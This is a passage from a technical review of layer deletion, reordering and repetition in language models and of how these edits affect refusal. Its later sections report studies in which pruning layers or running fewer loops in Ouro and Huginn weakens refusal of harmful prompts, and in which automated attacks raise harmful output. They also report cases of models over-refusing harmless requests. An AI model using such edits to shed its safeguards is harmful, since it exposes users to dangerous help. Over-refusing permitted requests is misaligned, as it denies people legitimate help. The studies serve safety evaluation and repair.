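| The chosen block's gain vanishes on new questions | lucky selection |
| The gain vanishes with shuffled options, lenient scoring and a generous token limit | benchmark format |

Even a smaller test would be informative. It could repeat Ng's block in Qwen2-72B, layers 45 to 51, with and without damping, and do the same with a few dozen random seven-layer blocks from the middle of the model. If the random blocks did about as well, the circuit that Ng believes layers 45 to 51 form would not be special.

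## Deleting and reordering layers: what is redundant and what breaks

If a model still works when some of its layers run twice, those layers may do so little that deleting them would be harmless too. Researchers have tested deletion more thoroughly than repetition. They have removed close to half the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model with almost no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. But in small models, much smaller cuts have wiped out the ability to do arithmetic or call a function correctly, and have sharply lowered the share of harmful requests the models refuse.

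### Three meanings of "redundant"

People call a layer redundant for at least three reasons, and each has its own test:

- The layer changes its input only a little. The test compares the vector before and after the layer.
- The layer can trade places with its neighbour. The test swaps the two and checks whether the model's predictions change.
- A given task doesn't need the layer. The test deletes it and runs the task again.

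A layer can seem redundant on one test and not on another. A layer that barely changes the vector can still be essential, because a small correction may decide the answer. Two layers that look up different facts might work equally well in either order, although the model needs both. A layer that matters only for French text can be deleted without affecting the score on an English maths test.

Garcia's *No Free Swap* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter when picking layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer chosen by the similarity of internal vectors raised perplexity by 9.6 percent, while deleting the layer that swapped most easily raised it by only 2.5 percent. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3 and 10.2 percent. Garcia also tried a replacement test, which overwrites one layer's weights with another's. It was much worse than the swap test at identifying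 which layers to delete in Qwen3-8B, but the two were equally good for Llama 3.1 8B, so a test that works for one model may not work for another.

### Block Influence and angular distance

The best-known measure of how much a layer changes its input is Block Influence, from Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the vector that enters a layer and the vector that leaves it. Here it is for vectors of two numbers:

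```
input (4, 0)  + update (0, 3)  =  output (4, 3)
cosine  =  (4 × 4) / (4 × 5)           =  0.80
Block Influence                        =  0.20

input (40, 0) + update (0, 3)  =  output (40, 3)
cosine  =  (40 × 40) / (40 × 40.11)    =  0.997
Block Influence                        =  0.003
```

The same update scores about seventy times lower when the incoming vector is ten times longer. The measure also doesn't capture whether any later layer depends on the 3.

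Men and colleagues averaged Block Influence over a sample of text and deleted the layers with the lowest scores. Removing 27 percent of Llama 2 7B's weights this way lowered its average over 13 benchmarks from 47.78 to 41.24, which they report as 86 percent of the original performance. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.39 to 43.96, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.40 to 0.67.

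The 86 percent figure overstates how much performance the pruned model kept, even apart from the summaries. One of the 13 tests, CMNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one Chinese sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. The intact model scored 32.99 and the pruned one 32.95, both about what guessing would give. The intact model had no measurable ability to lose on this test, but those points still count as performance retained. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, the score fell from 77.91 to 66.43. The pruned model kept 85 percent of the original score but only 59 percent of the original margin over guessing.

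Deleting the last layer did unusual damage, raising perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Nearly all of the increase came from removing its MLP, since deleting only the attention part raised perplexity only to 7.65. Men and colleagues suspect that the last MLP effectively works as part of the output head.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, whose preprint also dates from March 2024, removed whole blocks instead of separately chosen layers. They measured the angle between the vector entering layer l and the vector entering layer l + n:

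```
d  =  (1/π) · arccos( cosine similarity of x(l) and x(l+n) )
```

The angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The two examples above would score 0.205 and 0.024. For a chosen n, Gromov and colleagues computed d for every possible starting layer, deleted the n-layer block with the smallest d, and healed the model with QLoRA on at least 164 million tokens of ordinary web text.

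MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were deleted, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45 to 55 percent of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. A simpler method, deleting the deepest layers except the last, performed poorly before healing but almost as well as the first method after it.

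The flat stretch arises partly because MMLU measures only whether the model ranks the right letter above the three others, so its confidence in that letter can fall considerably before the score changes. The model's predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse with every cut, even after healing, as did its accuracy on GSM8K and the common-sense test HellaSwag.

Gromov and colleagues suggested that the losses might occur because the deeper layers are needed for reasoning, or because errors build up when a model writes a long answer. To distinguish between these explanations, they had the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat at first, which favours the first explanation. However, the intact model scored only about 43 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly, so written reasoning was not much help on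 this test.

### Skipping, swapping and running layers side by side

A small change of direction is only indirect evidence that the model can do without a layer. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the layers of frozen models and measured the result. Most of their tests used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. On a six-layer model, the edits to the middle would look like this:

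```
normal           0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5
skip             0 → 5
repeat centre    0 → 3 → 3 → 3 → 3 → 5
reverse          0 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 5
random order     0 → 2 → 4 → 1 → 3 → 5
parallel         0 → average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 → 5
```

Repeating the centre layer in place of the other middle layers did by far the most harm, and quickly reduced the model to guessing. The other edits, from most to least harmful, were skipping the middle layers, running them in parallel, reversing them and running them in a random order. Random order may have beaten exact reversal because it leaves some layers in their original sequence. The middle layers can evidently process one another's output, but they do different jobs, since copies of one can't replace the rest. Nearly every edit hurt performance on maths and science questions most. Running layers in parallel, for example, lowered scores gradually on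 most tests but ruined them on GSM8K, a maths test.

The parallel version improved when the model fed the averaged vector through the same layers several times. Sun, Pickett and colleagues compare layers to painters who share a canvas, one of whom may add wheels only after another has painted a car. Repetition gives each layer a chance to respond to what the others have added. There is also a plainer reason, which follows from the averaging. With M layers in parallel, one round gives

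```
x  +  (1/M) · ( F_1(x) + F_2(x) + ... + F_M(x) )
```

so each layer contributes only 1/M of its usual update, and it takes about M rounds to add the full amount. The best number of rounds did grow roughly in proportion to M. This is the same shrinking of updates that made looping a frozen model less harmful.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested much smaller edits, deleting one layer or swapping two adjacent layers at every position in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers tolerated the edits better. Editing the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was also catastrophic in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

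That last result matters for layer duplication because every swap includes a short backward jump. In the path 0 → 1 → 3 → 2 → 4, layer 2 receives a vector that already contains layer 3's update. For one-layer jumps in the middle of these models, this unfamiliar input did less harm than losing a layer's contribution altogether, although Ng's reasoning suggested that backward jumps should do much more harm than skips.

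### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages, which would explain why the ends are fragile and the middle is not.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine fragments into words and names | attention concentrates on the last few tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | build up a description of what the text is about | facts become easier to read from the vectors, but the next token doesn't |
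| Prediction ensembling | turn this description into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | remove leftovers and adjust confidence | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

In ensembling, many neurons each contribute to the prediction of the next token. Lad and colleagues tested this by trying to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "-ing". Predictions from groups of neurons were more accurate than those from any single neuron, and sometimes more accurate than the model's own. If many components contribute to a prediction, deleting one layer removes only a few of the contributions.

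Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and averages may hide how particular kinds of token behave. The models they tested were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Still, the scheme roughly matches Ng's distinction between the outer and middle layers.

### The Curse of Depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ease of removing deeper layers to pre-layer normalisation (Pre-LN), which rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention part and each MLP. Nearly all current language models use Pre-LN because it keeps training stable. Since each layer sees an input of standard size, it tends to write an update of similar size wherever it sits, while the residual stream vector to which these updates are added keeps getting longer.

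To see the effect, suppose the token embedding has length 1 and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it:

| Layer | Length of incoming vector | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.293 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.057 |
| 31 | 5.7 | 0.015 |
| 79 | 8.9 | 0.006 |

Layer 79 adds exactly as much new information as layer 0 but turns the vector far less. It also receives a weaker training signal. Sun, Song and colleagues show that a layer's derivative (how its output responds to small changes in its input) is the identity plus a term that shrinks as the stream grows, so in the limit the layer passes those changes through unaltered.

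How close real models come to this limit depends on how fast the stream's variance grows with depth. The paper's abstract describes the growth as exponential, but the proof, which assumes random and independent weights, shows only that it is between linear and exponential. Very deep layers become nearly inert if the growth is exponential, but can keep contributing if it is linear, as in the table.

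The best evidence for the account is a controlled experiment in which Sun, Song and colleagues trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised the vector. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any single layer after the first made little difference. In the other model, which normalised after each addition, the deep layers mattered and the early ones could be removed with little effect. The placement of normalisation therefore seems to influence which layers are dispensable, at least in models this small.

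Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised vector in layer l by √l. It lowered the training loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But Kapl and colleagues found that it didn't improve the use of later layers on any of their three measures, and that computation moved towards earlier layers. Growing a model during training did increase the use of its depth, with or without LayerNorm Scaling. The remedy may well help training for a reason other than the intended one.

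### Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on unused depth

More recent work mostly agrees that models get less out of their later layers, though these layers are far from useless. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the second half of the stack had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The later layers refine the prediction for the current token and contribute little to the processing of other tokens.

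Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems, either for more difficult maths or for questions that chain several facts together. When they matched the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. The larger model seems to spread the same work over more and smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports under-used depth in base models, instruct models and models trained for long reasoning, all from the Qwen2.5 line, so post-training evidently does not fix it.

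Experiments that vary depth suggest that adding layers has diminishing returns. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that individual layers contribute less in deeper models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs at up to 512 layers. Standard Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. DeepNet, an older method for very deep networks, improved at every depth, as did the paper's own method, which widens the residual stream. Most models that hobbyists edit have 28 to 80 layers, a range in which added depth still helped the Pre-LN models.

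Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, object to a common inference in this literature, that similar vectors mean idle layers. Their measure of effective depth equals 1 if the vectors at all L layers have the same pattern of similarities across texts, and L if the layers are unrelated. They prove that even when every layer writes something entirely new, the measure is

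```
2L / (L + 1)        for L = 64:   128 / 65  ≈  1.97
```

and so never reaches 2. Each vector contains the sum of everything before it, which makes neighbouring vectors similar whatever the layers do. Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested scored 20 to 44 percent below even this value, largely because different layers' updates resemble one another. That is some evidence of overlapping work. But a raw similarity score, including a low Block Influence, mostly reflects the addition itself.

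### Four small models with layers deleted

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured which abilities are destroyed by deleting layers. They pruned four instruct models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters by Block Influence, always keeping the first layer. They then tested structured output (JSON that follows a given template), function calling (choosing a software function and filling in its arguments correctly), instruction following (IFEval), maths (GSM8K), knowledge (MMLU) and safety. The safety test used 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, and its score is the average of the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on the harmless ones.

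The table gives each score in percent before and after pruning, without healing. The second number in each pair is the original score multiplied by the fraction of it that Dhoka and colleagues report the model kept.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers deleted | 12, 13 | 13–16, 24–26 | 6, 20–22 | 8, 13 |
| Layers in the original | 16 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
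| Function calling | 54 → 0 | 86 → 0 | 69 → 3 | 54 → 2 |
| Maths | 47 → 3 | 48 → 0 | 39 → 2 | 62 → 1 |
| Structured output | 32 → 2 | 78 → 3 | 71 → 15 | 60 → 29 |
| Instruction following | 45 → 19 | 38 → 8 | 45 → 15 | 60 → 40 |
| Knowledge | 32 → 24 | 58 → 33 | 43 → 37 | 36 → 26 |
| Safety, combined score | 83 → 62 | 73 → 58 | 74 → 57 | 85 → 72 |

Every model lost almost all of its ability to call functions and do maths. Many of the failures were basic. For example, after losing two of its sixteen layers, Llama produced readable JSON for only 10 percent of the structured-output prompts. Dhoka and colleagues chose how many layers to delete separately for each model so that some ability would remain to measure, so the columns show what breaks within each model but can't be used to rank the models by toughness. Lighter cuts followed the same pattern. Qwen still lost essentially all of its maths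 and function calling with four layers deleted instead of seven. After losing one layer, Llama kept only 35 percent of its maths score but at least 75 percent of every other score.

Knowledge and safety look much healthier, but both scores have a floor. Guessing gets a quarter of the MMLU questions right. A model that never refuses anything scores 50 on the safety test, because it fails every unsafe prompt and passes every harmless one. Dhoka and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of each model's lead over the floor survived. For Qwen's knowledge score this is

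```
(score after − chance) / (score before − chance)
    =  (33 − 25) / (58 − 25)   ≈  0.24
```

compared with 0.57 without the correction. OLMo's figure falls from 0.72 to 0.09, and Llama's from 0.76 to −0.05, which means that the pruned Llama was guessing. (Both had started only a little above chance, so their corrected figures are shaky.) Only SmolLM2 kept most of its knowledge, at 0.68. The corrected safety figures range from 0.29 to 0.64. The correction also weakens one of the paper's findings. The order in which abilities broke agreed closely across the four models on the raw scores, with a coefficient of 0.92 where 1 is perfect agreement, but only moderately after correction, at 0.62.

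The pruned OLMo kept 72 percent of its MMLU score but solved only one maths problem in a hundred, so testing it on MMLU alone would miss most of the damage. An average over many multiple-choice tests has the same flaw, because each question needs only one usable judgement, while a function call needs a whole run of correct tokens. Suppose an edited model agrees with the original on 95 percent of tokens, the top of the range that Lad and colleagues found. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of reproducing a 20-token function call exactly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Most of those disagreements would be harmless changes of wording in ordinary prose, but a single missing bracket makes a JSON answer useless.

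### What healing restored

Dhoka and colleagues healed each model on answers that its own unpruned version had written. The standard run used one million tokens, divided equally among five of the tested abilities (all but knowledge) and a general pool, and trained a small set of added weights in every layer. This table shows the percentage of the original score that the healed models reached:

| Ability and healing budget | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
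|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 1M tokens | 88 | 54 | 93 | 97 |
| Maths, 1M tokens | 38 | 21 | 15 | 21 |
| Maths, 4.48M tokens | 58 | 29 | 34 | 37 |

Function calling recovered quickly in three of the models, which suggests that deleting layers had mainly disrupted the format of the calls. Maths recovered slowly and only partly. Even these recovery figures are probably too high, because the healing data closely resembled the tests. The maths portion, for instance, came from the GSM8K training problems.

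The longer run also made SmolLM2's function calling fall back from 93 to 77 percent. Dhoka and colleagues also tested a planning method that used short trial runs to choose the data mixture. When they counted the tokens used in the trials, healing for longer on equal shares worked as well as the planning method or better in every model.

### Refusals after deletion and healing

Pruning caused a large drop in refusals that the combined safety score does not show. The four models refused between 66 and 97 percent of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29 and 51 percent afterwards. The layers were chosen only because they changed the vector little, without any intent to weaken the models' safeguards.

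The drop does not show how much harmful help the pruned models would give, because Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were actually harmful. A program counted a reply as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared near its start, and counted everything else as compliance, including gibberish. It agreed with a human reader on 92 percent of 240 replies, but models that could barely produce readable JSON may well have produced some gibberish here too.

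Healing changed refusals again, and whether they rose or fell depended on the data. The two figures marked "about" in the table below are calculated from the combined score and the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

| Model and healing mixture, 1M tokens | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before pruning | 97 | 51 |
| Qwen, equal shares | about 99 | 59 |
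| Qwen, shares in proportion to damage | about 68 | 9 |
| Qwen, planned mixture without safety examples | 50 | 6 |
| SmolLM2, equal shares | 75 | 21 |
| SmolLM2, planned mixture | 43 | 8 |

The original Qwen refused half of the harmless prompts, and healing on the original's own answers restored that fault. Healing on the planned mixture removed most of the over-refusal, but the model then failed to refuse half of the unsafe prompts. The combined safety scores of the two healed models, 70 and 72, don't show this difference.

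The results also show that a short repair can bring refusals back. The equal-shares run used only about 170,000 tokens of safety examples. That amount has not been tested on larger models, or on prompts unlike those in the healing data.

### From easy deletion to easy repetition

For a layer that changes its input only slightly, deletion and repetition are both small disturbances. Suppose nine middle layers each write an update of length 1, all at right angles, and write the same thing whenever they run. The distance between the edited vector and the normal one is then

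```
delete all nine layers                   √9          =  3
run the block of nine twice              √9          =  3
replace all nine with the centre layer   √(8 + 8²)   ≈  8.5
```

In the last case, eight updates are missing and the centre layer's update appears eight extra times, so the excess piles up in one direction. This would explain why repeating the centre layer was the worst edit in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, and why that result doesn't rule out Ng's method, which repeats a run of different layers once and deletes nothing. (Running a model built to loop, such as Ouro, for fewer loops is a different kind of cut, since every weight still gets used.)

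The ease of deleting layers therefore supports the claim that some models still work when layers are repeated, but it gives no reason to expect repetition to improve them. If anything, the finding that models do not use more layers on harder problems counts against the idea that a second pass through the same layers adds useful reasoning steps.

The easiest layers to delete are not necessarily the best to repeat. Gromov and colleagues could remove most of the deepest layers and keep the MMLU score, but Ng found that repeating almost any of the last 20 layers of Qwen2-72B lowered its maths scores. Deleting deep layers also hurt maths performance. On this evidence, the deep layers look redundant only when a test requires single-letter answers.

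## Ouro and Huginn: refusal in models built to repeat their layers

An ordinary model with repeated or deleted layers runs a sequence of layers that it never ran in training, so a change in its refusals may only reflect general damage. Looped models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers trained them to repeat layers, and users can change the number of passes, or loops, without changing any weights. Researchers have measured refusal at each loop count in two families of looped models, Ouro and Huginn.

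### Two looped designs

If both designs had six layers, their paths would look like this:

```
Ouro      (0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5) × 4
Huginn    0 → 1 → (2 → 3) × 32 → 4 → 5
```

Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, 1.4 billion parameters with 24 layers and 2.6 billion with 48. Running an ordinary model's whole stack twice destroyed it in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but Ouro learned to work this way over 7.7 trillion tokens of training. The output head can read the vector after any loop, and training rewarded good predictions after every loop. A small exit gate estimates when further loops would stop helping.

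Each size also has a "Thinking" version, fine-tuned on 8.3 million examples of maths, code, science and conversation. The listed fine-tuning data includes no separate safety set, so Ouro's refusals presumably come from examples scattered through general instruction data. The versions without this fine-tuning also refuse harmful requests, probably because their pretraining ended with a large amount of question-and-answer data.

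Geiping and colleagues released Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, in 2025. It runs its first and last sections once and repeats only the middle block, an average of 32 times in training. This is close to what Ng's theory of middle layers would suggest.

### More loops than the final training used

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. Both model sizes became less harmful as the number of loops increased from one to eight, although the later stages of training had used only four. At four loops, the Thinking versions had harmfulness rates of 0.9 percent (three prompts) and 0.3 percent (one prompt).

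Ouro was trained with eight loops for its first three trillion tokens, so running it with five to eight was not entirely new. Zhu and colleagues switched to four because training had become unstable. Lower harmfulness does not necessarily mean more refusals, since a useless reply also gets a low score. The two models without the Thinking fine-tuning lost only two or three points on MMLU when going from four loops to eight, so they could probably still give helpful replies. But Ouro-2.6B-Thinking fell from 76 to 39 percent on a set of olympiad problems. Zhu and colleagues did not report over-refusal rates at any loop count, so the extra loops may also have made the models refuse more harmless requests.

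### Fewer loops

Companies that serve a looped model can save money by running fewer loops. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how this affects refusals. The study used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from public test sets, and 120 maths problems from GSM8K. A separate language model, trained to judge safety, labelled each reply as harmful or not and as a refusal or not, with help from a check for common refusal phrases.

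Shallow settings often produce broken text, which the judge may count as harmful help if it stays on topic and doesn't refuse. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded replies in which more than 25 percent of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or in which more than 2 percent of pairs of neighbouring words were the same word twice. The table gives results in percent, and its refusal and compliance figures cover only the replies that passed this filter.

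| Model | Loops | Maths | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harmful compliance | Replies to harmful prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 37.7 |
| | 2 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 99.2 |
| | 4 | 77.5 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 100 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7 | 59.6 | 13.3 | 34.4 | 96.2 |
| | 2 | 78.3 | 86.2 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 100 |
| | 4 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 100 |

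With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89 percent of its maths accuracy, but its harmful compliance rose from 3.8 to 20.5 percent (from 10 replies to 53). An operator who tested only maths would see a modest loss of accuracy and miss the rise in harmful compliance.

The model kept 89 percent of its maths accuracy and 81 percent of its refusals. Its harmful compliance was 5.3 times higher, but that ratio makes the gap between the two losses look larger than it is because harmful compliance started near zero. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking lost very little of either maths accuracy or refusal at two loops. At one loop, refusal fell further than maths accuracy in all three models with a full set of results, but the difference was statistically significant only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

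Azizi and colleagues checked the result in four ways:

- They let the model answer normally.
- They cut off its reasoning after a fixed length and made it answer.
- They shortened the replies to each prompt to the same length at every loop count.
- They generated no text, and compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a fixed refusal.

The first three methods nearly agreed at two loops and above. The fourth supported the result in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, where the share of harmful prompts on which the model preferred the complying sentence rose from 41 percent at four loops to 77 percent at one, with almost no change on harmless prompts. The fourth method found no such shift in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. It also predicts poorly what a model will write, because the ordinary Ouro-1.4B preferred the complying sentence on 90 percent of harmful prompts at four loops but refused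 89 percent of them in its written replies.

Changing the judge mattered more. With a larger version of the judge, measured harmful compliance at one loop fell from 62 to 47 percent in the smaller Thinking model and from 34 to 20 percent in the larger one. Harmful compliance still rose at low loop counts.

### Recognising harm without refusing

After one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking already has nearly all the information it needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a failure to recognize harm probably doesn't explain the effect of running fewer loops. Azizi and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal vector after each loop. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four.

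But information in a vector affects the output only if later computation uses it. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the model refuses when the second is large. If harmful prompts produce (3, 0) and harmless ones produce (0, 0), a classifier can separate them perfectly, yet the model never refuses. Azizi and colleagues think something similar happens in Ouro. At each loop count, they computed a refusal direction, along which the vectors for refused and answered prompts differ. The direction after one loop was 61 degrees from the final one in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, but only 33 degrees from it in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which also kept more of its refusals.

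They then changed the vectors directly. Suppressing the final direction at four loops lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95 to 13 percent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98 to 75 percent in its Thinking version and from 95 to 89 percent in the larger one. Adding the direction at one loop raised refusals in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from 32 to 91 percent on harmful prompts and from 49 to 69 percent on harmless ones. In the other two models it raised both rates by similar amounts. One direction explains most of the refusals in one model and some of them in the others. It can't fully explain refusal even at one loop, where the final direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.887 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, yet the model refused only 32 percent of the harmful ones.

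Zhu and colleagues had explained the same trend differently. They plotted the vectors of 200 prompts in two dimensions and saw the harmful and harmless groups move apart as the number of loops increased, which suggested that the model was getting better at distinguishing them. The two findings are compatible because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of each vector, and the classifier may have used the missing part.

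One published pair of replies shows that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. Asked about insider trading, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking refused when run with four loops. With one loop, it wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal and that it should give no instructions, but then outlined the process anyway, with several warnings. The outline was too general to be much use, but the judge counted it as harmful compliance.

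Ouro's exit gate did not run harmful prompts through more loops than harmless ones, so Azizi and colleagues conclude that it offers no protection. Their figures for Ouro-1.4B are more encouraging. They measured the refusal gap, which is how many percentage points more often a model refuses harmful prompts than harmless ones. With the gate set to exit most readily, the model used 46 percent of the full computation and had a gap of 70 points. The gap was 71 points at full depth and an estimated 47 with a fixed loop count using the same amount of computation as the gate. The gate gave no comparable benefit in the two Thinking models.

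### Safety training at random depths

Safety training that corrects only the output of the last loop doesn't force the model to refuse after fewer loops. Azizi and colleagues therefore trained small sets of added weights on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, mixed with 1,200 ordinary examples. For one version, training corrected the output of the last loop, as is usual, while for the other it corrected the output of a loop chosen at random for each example.

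Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful compliance in Ouro-1.4B at one loop, but the usual kind did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Averaged over three training runs, the model refused 90 percent of harmless prompts at one loop after the usual training, compared with 55 percent after random-depth training and 40 percent before either. The refusal gap was 7 points with the usual training and 43 with random depths. At two loops the gaps were much closer, at 61 and 69 points respectively, and the ranges of the three runs overlapped. Maths accuracy at four loops averaged 79 percent after the usual training and 75 percent after random-depth training, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 120 problems.

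Random-depth training makes running two or three loops safer, but with one loop the model still refuses more than half of all harmless requests, so it isn't usable at that setting.

On Huginn, random-depth training kept harmful compliance low, but evidently did so partly by making the model refuse harmless requests too. Harmful compliance was 4 percent or less at every setting tested from one to 32 loops, whereas after the usual training it was 3 percent at 32 loops and 19 percent at four. The refusal gap was smaller than with the usual training at every setting from four loops up, for example 38 points instead of 45 at four, and it was zero at one loop.

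### Results that do not fit a simple trend

In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the two Ouro models without the Thinking fine-tuning on four sets of harmful prompts. They also ran automated attacks, which search for a wording that gets past a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier judged harmful.

| Model and prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
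|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B, under attack | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | 41.1 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B, under attack | 48.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.5 |

Wang and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B was about as safe at one loop as at four on plain requests, whereas Azizi and colleagues found 27 percent harmful compliance at one loop and 8 percent at four. Different prompts and judges probably account for part of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues did not filter out broken text, and they told their classifier not to count vague or very short replies as harmful, so garbled one-loop replies would tend to count as safe. Both studies found Ouro-1.4B considerably more harmful at two loops than at four.

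When the models are attacked, the trend reverses and more loops lead to more harmful replies. A plausible reason is that an attack only succeeds if the model is capable enough to follow the disguised request and write a real answer. The reversal isn't universal either, since harmful compliance was highest at one loop when Azizi and colleagues tried three common attack prompts on the Thinking models.

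Wang and colleagues also cast doubt on training at several depths as a general repair. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. Training all four loops of Ouro-1.4B this way left 21.9 percent of its replies harmful under attack, compared with 21.1 percent when they trained only the last loop. But both replies were unsafe in 44 percent of their training pairs, so the model often learned only to prefer one harmful answer to another. The random-depth training used explicit refusals, and this difference may matter more than which loops are trained.

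The paper's own method, SafeBridge, labels each reply as safe or unsafe, gives loops two to four their own small adjustable weights, and passes information from the second loop directly to later ones. It reduced harmful replies under attack to 4.6 percent in Ouro-1.4B and 9.9 percent in Ouro-2.6B. The rate at which the model refused harmless prompts again depended on the loop count. At two loops, Ouro-1.4B refused 52 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 8 percent before any training. At four loops, it refused only 6 percent.

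### Ordinary models cut short

To test whether any reduction in computation would weaken refusals, Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary 28-layer model. With only seven layers left, the model wrote strings of meaningless syllables, which the judge labelled as refusals for 95 percent of harmful prompts and 99 percent of harmless ones. The coherence filter let most of these strings through because it only catches repetition, and random syllables rarely repeat. The seven-layer results are therefore not evidence about refusal.

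Smaller cuts make a fairer comparison:

| Layers removed from Qwen3-1.7B | Replies to harmful prompts kept (%) | Maths (%) | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6 | 73.3 | 80.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 98.1 | 63.3 | 78.4 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 45.8 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 56.8 | 12.5 | 27.0 |

Refusals fall here, but more slowly than maths performance, the reverse of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Azizi and colleagues conclude that ordinary models lose the ability to answer before they lose refusal. The evidence is limited beyond the first row of cuts, because the filter discarded about two thirds of the replies when two layers were removed. The filter may also favour refusals, since a one-line apology has less room for repetition than a long answer.

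Dhoka and colleagues, by contrast, reported a sharp drop in refusals after deleting layers from small models. Much of the disagreement could come from how the two teams counted incoherent replies. Both tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When Azizi and colleagues removed six of its layers, only 60 of the 260 replies to harmful prompts passed the coherence filter, and all 60 were refusals. The refusal rate is 100 percent if only coherent replies are counted, but 23 percent if the rest are counted as compliance, or somewhat more if some of the rest begin with an apology and are counted as refusals. Dhoka and colleagues used the second kind of rule. The studies also removed different numbers of layers, so the counting rule may not explain the whole difference.

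### Does a second pass weaken or strengthen refusal?

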